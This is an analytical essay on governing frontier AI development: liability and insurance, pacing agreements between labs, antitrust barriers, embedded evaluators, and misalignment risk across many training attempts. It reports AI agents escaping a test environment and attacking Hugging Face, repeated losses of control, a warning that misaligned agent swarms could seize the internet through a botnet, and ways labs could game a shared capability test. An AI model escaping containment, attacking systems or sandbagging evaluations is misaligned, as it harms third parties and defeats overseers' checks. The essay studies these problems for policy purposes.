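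The $1.3 trillion figure is realistic or a little low. Hindustan Times cites a possible valuation of about $2 trillion for Anthropic, which would raise its owners' share of the risk to 20 percent. But the company has only $131 billion in cash, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Victims could also claim the rest of the business, but buyers would not pay $2 trillion for a company whose model had just done $10 trillion of damage.

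If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the developer's expected damages for that outcome are zero. The developer's staff would still want to avoid dying, but liability would give them no further reason to prevent it.

Liability deters companies less when they have less to lose. A startup worth $2 billion that caused $50 billion of harm could pay for only 4 percent of it. If developers that fall behind are also the most tempted to take risks, liability may do the least to deter them.

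A single project would not solve this. A private monopoly might have more money, but not enough to pay damages for human extinction. A national project would belong to the US government, which people can generally sue only where it has consented.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Courts cannot collect after a catastrophe, when the company may no longer exist and there may be no victims left to compensate.

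In the example above, the developer's owners bear $13 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm, which leaves $87 billion uncovered. Suppose the model also has a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss. A punitive award of $870 billion for the near miss would add 10 percent of that, or $87 billion, to the owners' expected loss. If the $20 billion precaution halves the chance of each event, it now saves the owners $50 billion, the same as it saves the public, so they will pay for it.

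The scheme works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one were below about 6.7 percent, the award would have to exceed $1.3 trillion, and the company couldn't pay that either. The court would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that didn't happen, and small errors in the probability would change the award by hundreds of billions of dollars. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's actual loss. An award of $870 billion for a near miss that did $100 million of damage would be 8,700 times the loss.

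One reader of Weil's post objected that companies might prevent near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. A filter that stopped half of all near misses but did nothing to prevent the disaster would save the developer in the example $43.5 billion in expected damages. Weil accepts that this could happen. He would make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a company pays most for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That seems right in principle, but the court would also have to estimate how closely the risks are connected.

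Some disasters may also come without warning. Weil concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability has trouble with risks too large for any damages award to cover when near misses are unlikely.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Another way around the limit is to require developers to buy liability insurance. The startup worth $2 billion would have to buy $50 billion of cover before it could operate, and at a 1 percent risk a fair premium would be $500 million. Without insurance, its owners' expected loss would be only $20 million. If insurers charge careful companies less, the startup has a reason to take care before anyone sues.

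As Harvard College (2026) summarized it for a talk, Weil's current framework combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, also recommends mandatory insurance, but only for certain AI applications.

Civilian nuclear power is the usual precedent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts that American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, which helped bring about the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act settled who would be liable for an accident, required operators to carry insurance, and had the government cover losses beyond that coverage in a major accident. Insurers seem to have done their part well, putting considerable effort into pricing the risk of each reactor site.

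*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI and notes that the Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap was meant to let companies enter a dangerous business in 1957, but it reduces their reason to prevent the worst accidents. Reactor operators also need a federal license, so nobody relied on insurance alone to keep reactors safe. Copying Price-Anderson for AI without the licenses would leave out much of what controlled the risk.

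It would be worth copying the American rule, in place since the 1970s, that nuclear reactor operators must contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any plant. This gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety. Under a similar rule, five AI developers worth $1.3 trillion each could together pay up to $6.5 trillion toward a $10 trillion disaster. The careless developer would still lose no more than $1.3 trillion, but the other four would have a strong reason to watch it.

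Available insurance falls far short of $10 trillion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", can cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million. Europe's nuclear treaty, the Paris Convention, requires a combined total of at least €1.5 billion from private insurers, the national government and other member states, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which is several times OpenAI's cover but a tiny fraction of $10 trillion.

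### Lawsuits and statutes in 2026

American courts have not yet settled whether a developer is liable for what its chatbot tells a user. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts agree, victims will be unable to sue under strict liability for defective products. On November 25, the company was still asking the court to dismiss the amended claims (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Settlements also slow the development of the law because they end cases without a ruling. Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, agreed in January to settle a suit over a teenager's suicide.

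*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that California has barred AI developers from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

California is also suing over something close to a near miss. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its conduct was a public nuisance, which in state law means a harm to a community or a large number of people. IBTimes UK reports that the state wants changes to OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 reported losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000. A court might count differently, and the profits could be worth far more, but $200,000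 is tiny compared with the awards Weil's theory would require.

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits want an immediate court injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Their claims rely on California's unfair competition law and public nuisance.

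Florida's attorney general has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want an order to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

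Injunctions like these would be regulation by a judge and would give up the main advantage of liability, which is that nobody has to decide in advance what is safe. The nonprofits' injunction would at least bind five competitors at once, while Florida's would bind only OpenAI, and the others could use the time to overtake it.

Congress might limit state rules but probably not ordinary lawsuits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar new state obligations on developers in three areas, including outside audits, but leave generally applicable law in place.

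The European Union has clearer rules for a narrower set of harms. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of negligence, and a court may presume the defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, property damage or lost data from a product on the market. Hugging Face could not have used the directive, because it is a company and the agents that attacked it were still in testing. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make negligence claims easier, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

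### Where liability is enough

Liability comes closest to solving the problem of unilateral release, provided that it comes with insurance. Without insurance, the most optimistic developer still releases first, because it expects to pay the least in damages. An insurer sets the premium by its own estimate of the danger instead of the developer's, and a company that can't find affordable cover learns how risky informed outsiders think its model is. This works for harms that an insurer can pay for and victims can trace, but it works badly for a published model that strangers have modified many times.

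Liability is a remedy for racing as long as developers can pay for the harm they cause. In the two-developer race from *To regulate or not*, a developer facing a careful rival gains by being careless unless its chance of a setback is above 75 percent. If a setback also does as much harm to outsiders as the prize is worth, and the careless developer must pay for it, that threshold falls to 37.5 percent. If the harm is nine times the prize, the threshold falls to 7.5 percent, provided the developer has that much money.

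Liability does much less to prevent developers from racing toward a catastrophe. The developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model already get nothing after a disaster, and they cut safety anyway, so a court would have nothing more to take from them. A legal minimum for safety would still be necessary. Liability also doesn't address the pressure to hurry that one company's progress puts on its rivals. Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to make a developer pay for that pressure.

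For a similar reason, liability mostly cannot fix coordination failure. The prospect of damages may make each company want to go more slowly, but a company cannot tell from this whether the others will slow down.

Liability can only supplement other rules for misaligned systems. It gives developers a reason to investigate agents that break out of test environments and to fix the cause, especially if courts adopt something like the punitive damages Weil proposes. But if a system behaved well until nobody could stop it, a court would have nothing to act on beforehand, so any protection against such a system has to come before training or use.

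## Why developers who want to slow down cannot do so alone

Even if all developers would prefer to slow down together, they may fail to do so because none can rely on the others to slow down. Two small games show how this problem differs from racing and why the difference matters for regulation.

### An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma

Two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 4 points, because the technology is safer and they still share the market. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that slows down while its rival races gets 0. The type of game depends on the payoff for racing while the rival slows down.

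| A developer's choice | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in the assurance game, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

If a lone racer gets 3, game theorists call this an assurance game. Each developer would rather slow down together and get 4 than race alone and get 3, but a developer that slows down while its rival races gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better only if p is above two thirds, so a developer that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to slow down will race. If the rival has the same doubts, it will race too, and each will get 2 when both wanted 4.

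The more rivals a developer has, the more it must trust each one before it will slow down. Suppose it has four rivals and will slow down only if the chance that all of them do the same is at least about two-thirds. If each rival is 90 percent reliable and they decide independently, that chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is just too low. The developer races even though it trusts each rival quite a lot. If each were 91 percent reliable, the chance would be 69 percent and the developer would slow down. With only two rivals, 82 percent each would be enough.

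This favors fewer developers, and a single project would have no rivals to trust. But the calculation also assumes the rivals decide independently. If a law or a frightening accident affects all four at once, the chance that they all slow down could be as high as 90 percent, even though no company has become more trustworthy.

If a lone racer gets 5 instead, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down if its rival slows down. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better either way, so assurance that the rival will slow down no longer helps.

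An enforced rule can help by penalizing racing. If a developer expects to lose more than 1 point in penalties for racing, it won't cheat on a rival that slows down, and if it expects to lose more than 2, it will slow down whatever its rival does. The penalty needed depends on how often regulators catch cheaters. To protect a rival that slows down, it must be more than 4 points if they catch a quarter of cheaters, but only more than 1.25 if they catch four fifths. If one point is worth $10 billion, a small sum for a company valued at over $1 trillion, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be far too small.

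Rivals can also punish a cheater by racing again once they notice. If the payoffs are yearly and the rivals notice after a month, the cheater gets about 2.25 for the year instead of 4. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than eight months. This informal enforcement could be good enough for ordinary products, but it works only if rivals can still catch up. If recursive self-improvement turns a short lead into a permanent one, punishment comes too late, and someone has to enforce the rule before any developer gains that lead.

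### Which game the developers are in

AI companies talk as if they are playing the assurance game. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute wrote that the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes that offer and takes it seriously. Felstead also quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who called the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each developer thinks it should defect.

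A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also offer to pause if everyone else does, though, because it gains most when its rivals slow down and it doesn't. The offer doesn't require the developer to do anything until everyone else accepts.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, and no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. If other lab leaders agreed with him, they would have refused even if they had been certain that every other lab would pause.

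The payoffs depend partly on what developers believe. Recursive self-improvement increases the reward for racing alone, which pushes developers toward the prisoner's dilemma. It also increases the danger, which could push them away from it, but only if they think a hastily built system might escape their control.

### Sharing incidents and safety findings

An information-sharing compact can change those beliefs. Suppose racing alone is worth 10 points if the resulting AI works and nothing if it causes a disaster, while slowing down together is worth 4. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent values racing alone at 5. If evidence from other labs raises its estimate to 70 percent, racing alone is worth only 3, and it would prefer to slow down if its rivals did. It switches only above 60 percent, which is a very high estimate. A developer that starts at 10 percent would need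 very strong evidence of danger, or a smaller prize, to switch.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes ways developers could work together on safety, including telling competitors about accidents and near misses, exchanging alignment methods, and testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, and announced an information-sharing agreement through it in March 2025. Felstead found very few public details about how the agreement works, and his list of Forum members does not include xAI.

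Sharing reports of a failure is most useful when the same failure could happen at other companies. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had suffered the Hugging Face attack itself, since similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry. To do that, companies need each other to describe failures in enough detail that they can look for the same weakness. A lab that does so helps its competitors and may embarrass itself, so an agreement that requires reporting should work better than voluntary sharing.

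To know whether a rival has slowed down, developers need a common measure of speed and someone to check it. Safety findings alone are not enough.

### A common measure of progress

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published measurements that labs usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards.

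Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives probability q to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token is −ln q. Log-perplexity is the average error over a long text the model has not seen before, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would score about 0.69.

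OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began solving open mathematics problems after it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI does not know what they will be.

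He proposes that developers commit not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

There may not be much time to agree on such a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the slower rate. The faster trend covers less than a year, so this is a rough guide at best.

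Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a limit. Pachocki himself lists several: developers use different test and training data, a score does not translate directly into performance on particular tasks, and chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its models in later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR employee who considers it better than measuring computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

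A shared test would need unusual protection against cheating. Companies normally try to make their models look good on tests, but under a limit they would want a dangerous model to look worse. They could submit an older model, or train the new one to predict the test text badly. An independent assessor would have to confirm that the tested model is the company's best.

Publishing progress could also make racing worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know one another's capabilities usually take more risks than teams that don't. If a competitor concludes from OpenAI's figures that it is just behind, it may hurry. The figures would help more if they came with a limit already in force, but The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to one.

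### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside bank employees.

Checking quickly whether rivals have slowed down makes it less dangerous to slow down first. In the assurance game, a developer that slows down alone gets a payoff of 0 because it finds out too late that its rival is still racing. Suppose evaluators tell it within weeks, so that it can speed up again and get 1.5. It will then slow down if there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will too, instead of two thirds. With four rivals, each would have to be about 76 percent likely to slow down, instead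 of just over 90 percent.

An evaluator who reports only to the company being checked might make that company safer, but would not reassure its competitors. To reassure them, the evaluator has to be able to tell them some of what it finds. It wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets, since competitors need only a short answer, such as whether a training run has started or whether a new model is helping to build the next one.

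METR has already shown that access to a developer can reveal findings the company wouldn't choose if it only wanted to reassure people. Anthropic invited METR researchers to review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. They attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

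Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully kept their promise to give evaluators employee-like access. They let evaluators in, but protecting their intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying. This matters for pacing because an evaluator who can read safety reports but cannot see what the main computing clusters are doing couldn't confirm that a company had paused.

### Waiting before a new model builds the next

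A waiting period limits how quickly AI can speed up its own development. As an experiment, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend that wait, which Amodei compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

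The comparison to a speed limit makes sense because a fixed delay matters more as development gets faster. Suppose a company needs six months to develop each model and cannot start until the previous one is available to help. A 90-day wait stretches the cycle to nine months, so the company builds a third fewer models per year. If AI shortened development to one month, the same wait would stretch the cycle to four months, and the company would build three quarters fewer. However fast development became, the company could build at most about four successive models a year. The maximum would be about six with a 60-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait, which would hardly count as a speed limit.

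The actual effect would be smaller because engineers could keep using the previous model while they waited, or make each new model a bigger improvement over the last. Somebody also has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, since Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that safety work may begin as soon as Anthropic approves a model for internal use. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, objects that Anthropic decides this for itself. The same experiment might improve both a model's alignment and its capabilities, so a legal waiting period would need an evaluator who can look at disputed projects.

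A legally required waiting period works in both games if it binds every domestic developer. Each company can be sure that the others must also wait, and large enough penalties remove the gain from cheating.

### How pacing went in 2026

In July 2026 a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" gave the idea its name. A post archived by The Code, evidently written by someone at Anthropic, says the company would prefer a rule that controls the pace of the very best models and does not restrict developers who are catching up. Smaller companies would then have no reason to oppose the rule, but the leaders would have to accept a shrinking lead.

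The Hugging Face attack made the idea urgent. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that after the attack OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, and slowed other development. OpenAI was repairing its own failure, so the pause is weak evidence of whether it would slow down for the sake of a general agreement.

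In his September 12 essay, Amodei argued that AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer because of its growing role in building its successors. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

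Altman replied for OpenAI the same day. He agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised independent evaluators with employee-like access (Financial Express, *We must slow the pace*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

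OpenAI's perplexity proposal followed in November, and Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay in support of it. Publishing the figures gave OpenAI's competitors useful information, so it was better evidence that the company was sincere than a statement of agreement would have been. But OpenAI had not yet accepted a limit on itself.

In his second essay, published eight days later on November 30, Amodei said that the six-week delay had moved pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January, and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. The company also kept some frontier models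 from general release while it improved its defenses against misuse, and Business Today reports that it was moving well over 100 people into security, alignment and monitoring.

In the games a developer either slows down or races, but a real developer can slow down a little, see whether anyone follows, and return to its earlier pace if nobody does. This gives it a way to build trust. Anthropic has taken such a step, but there is little sign yet that Google has followed. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and November 18. This is weak evidence, because a company can release products quickly while delaying its next training run, but competitors can see the releases and not the training schedule.

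### Objections to Anthropic's plan

Some critics think Amodei's plan is still much too fast. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices inadequate and says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes powerful AI can be built safely. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that it can't. The November delay also allowed plenty of progress. Smaller research projects continued, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9.

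Others object that pacing is not a ban. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks it can be safe. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. This is a good question for any developer, because the answer would show whether it is afraid to stop alone or doesn't want to stop at all. Amodei's last two reasons suggest that he wouldn't want to stop even if China did, though he might still want everyone to slow down.

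Some critics accuse these developers of self-interest. David Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and says their antitrust request is a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, quoted by Freedom Bunker, shares Sacks's worry about regulatory capture and thinks Amodei says too little about who would control the regulator.

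Anthropic's supporters can answer part of this. The Code's archived post notes that California's law exempts smaller companies and that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would restrict only the best models, which should help challengers. Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to answer, though it would apply even more strongly to the people running a single national project.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, so outsiders can't confirm the six-week delay. Anthropic's October 26 prospectus had also listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The blog post accepts that the schedule probably changed, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but many index funds had to buy them that day, so the price is not a good measure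 of what investors thought of the delay.

A company can profit from a slowdown and still be right to ask for one. Both developers in the assurance game want a common rule because it raises their payoff from 2 to 4. The public also gains if that increase comes from a lower chance of disaster, but it loses if the increase comes from developers spending less on research while customers keep paying high prices. Antitrust law exists to prevent that second kind of agreement.

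### What antitrust law may forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning they accept no justification. A joint pause by AI developers looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

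Felstead shows how the risk depends on the design. He starts from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies its competitors, who then pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes after meeting agreed safety thresholds. He considers three versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement, but each company is back to guessing what the others will do.
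- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still halts another company's work.
- The developers sign a pausing agreement with one another. A court might treat this as illegal per se.

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties for breaking the deal would make a pause credible. Felstead points out that they would also prove an agreement in court, so companies that want to reassure one another have to create evidence that could be used against them.

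Proving that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the transaction. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

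Some antitrust experts are less pessimistic. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent catastrophes increase output, and that the law protects restrictions that are a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have hurt themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight similarly recommends that companies invest jointly in safety research but set their own development timelines. That is good legal advice, but companies that follow it give each other no assurance that they will slow down.

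AI companies that negotiate a common safety standard could also turn it into a maximum. The European Commission, for example, fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. It's therefore safer if a government sets the standard or evaluators publish how far each company exceeds it.

### The lawsuit over the September statements

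On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Stan reports that their evidence consists of public statements and press reports, and that they do not allege the safety concerns are fake. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cite Amodei's remark that some coordination would need a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

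The plaintiffs may well lose, because competitors can lawfully respond to one another's public announcements if each decides independently, and Amodei and Altman had promised evaluators, not a particular speed. But the case gives other executives a reason to say less in public about what their companies would do if rivals slowed down, which is the information players in an assurance game need.

### Ways around the obstacle

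Officials have offered the companies meetings but not an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, who said regulation plus an exemption sounds like "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law can accommodate safety work and promised a meeting to any lab with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which both agencies said sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust trouble. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

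That seems right for incidents, test methods and model vulnerabilities. It is much less clear for release dates, training budgets and the speed of development, which competitors are supposed to decide separately.

The easiest remedy is new guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the FTC are updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when a court should judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration and say whether it would object. Neither remedy binds private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so guidance alone would not have stopped the *Buist* lawsuit.

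Congress could give stronger protection. In a March article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested a safe harbor for safety collaboration, or an exemption modeled on the one for sharing cybersecurity information. An exemption that covered agreements on the pace of development would let companies sign one, but it would not make them keep it, and in a prisoner's dilemma they would still want to cheat. It could also shelter the kind of cartel that Sacks describes. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks, to be used until Washington offers real leadership.

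Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but thinks it is the least likely one in the near term. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop when its models crossed certain thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. A statute could also impose the penalties that a private agreement lacks.

Merging the leading developers into one company would restrict competition more than a joint pause would, so antitrust law doesn't make a single project easier than a pause. The merger would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and a Congress willing to pass that act could instead require all the developers to wait.

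## Misaligned AI, the number of attempts, and licenses to train

Even developers that slow down together will eventually build new systems, and any of those systems might have goals its makers did not intend. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* compared building new systems to drawing balls from an urn, and thought this was a reason to have fewer projects, whether or not they race.

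### The urn in numbers

Let p be the chance that one attempt produces a misaligned system. If attempts are independent, all n of them turn out aligned with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one misaligned system is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If five developers each make one attempt with a 2 percent chance of misalignment, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. A single project that makes one such attempt has a risk of 2 percent.

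When p is small, the total risk is close to n × p, so halving the risk of each attempt helps about as much as halving the number of attempts. A license can reduce both. Suppose a regulator licenses only three of the five developers, and its safety conditions halve p to 1 percent. The total risk drops from 9.6 percent to 3.0 percent. Limiting the number of developers alone would have left it at 5.9 percent, and halving p alone would have left it at 4.9 percent. To match the single project's 2 percent, the license would have to cut each of the three developers' risk to about 0.67 percent.

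Nobody knows the real p, and it might differ between a single project and a company. A project with no rivals could take more care over each attempt, or it could have worse managers.

Besides fewer draws, the commenter ideally wanted a controlled process. People would inspect each new system carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research to improve the odds of later draws, and not draw again until they were confident. A training license is an attempt to get such a process with several developers.

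### Failures with a common cause

If the developers' failures are fully correlated, so that either all five systems are aligned or all are misaligned, the risk is 2 percent however many developers there are. This is an extreme case, but developers use similar methods, and a flaw in a standard training technique would affect them all.

The breaches of 2026 seem to have had some common causes. Amodei describes the Hugging Face attack as the most severe of the similar incidents across the industry. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also treats breakouts as an industry-wide problem. Companies that train agents in similar ways and test them in similar environments should expect similar accidents. But an agent that breaks out of a test would not necessarily try to take control of the world, so these incidents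 are only a rough guide to whether worse failures would happen at several companies at once.

Partial correlation between developers' failures reduces the total risk less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a shared flaw makes every developer fail, and each developer also has its own independent 1 percent chance of failing. The risk that at least one of five developers fails is then 5.9 percent, about three times the 2 percent risk from a single project.

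Uncertainty about how hard alignment is works in a similar way. Someone might think there is an 80 percent chance that current methods are sound, and a 20 percent chance that they are flawed enough to make each attempt 10 percent likely to fail. The average risk per attempt is still 2 percent, but five attempts carry a risk of 8.2 percent instead of the 9.6 percent they would carry if the risks were independent.

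Correlation also raises the chance that all five attempts fail, from about three in a billion if they are independent to 2 percent if they are fully correlated. If they all fail, nobody has an aligned system to use against the misaligned ones. Whether it is good for developers to be similar therefore depends on whether an aligned system can stop a misaligned one.

### Developers or training runs

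A single project that trains five generations of AI, each with an independent 2 percent chance of failure, faces the same 9.6 percent risk of at least one failure as five developers that train one each. In this formula, the number of developers matters only because it affects the number of attempts.

Attempts are hard to count. Zvi's *AI #195* lists five recent models from three companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. These may count as fewer than five attempts, because a company can make several models from one pre-training run, and a small model may not be able to do much harm even if it is misaligned. But further training can change the goals of a model that was safe when first tested, so one model may also count as more than one attempt.

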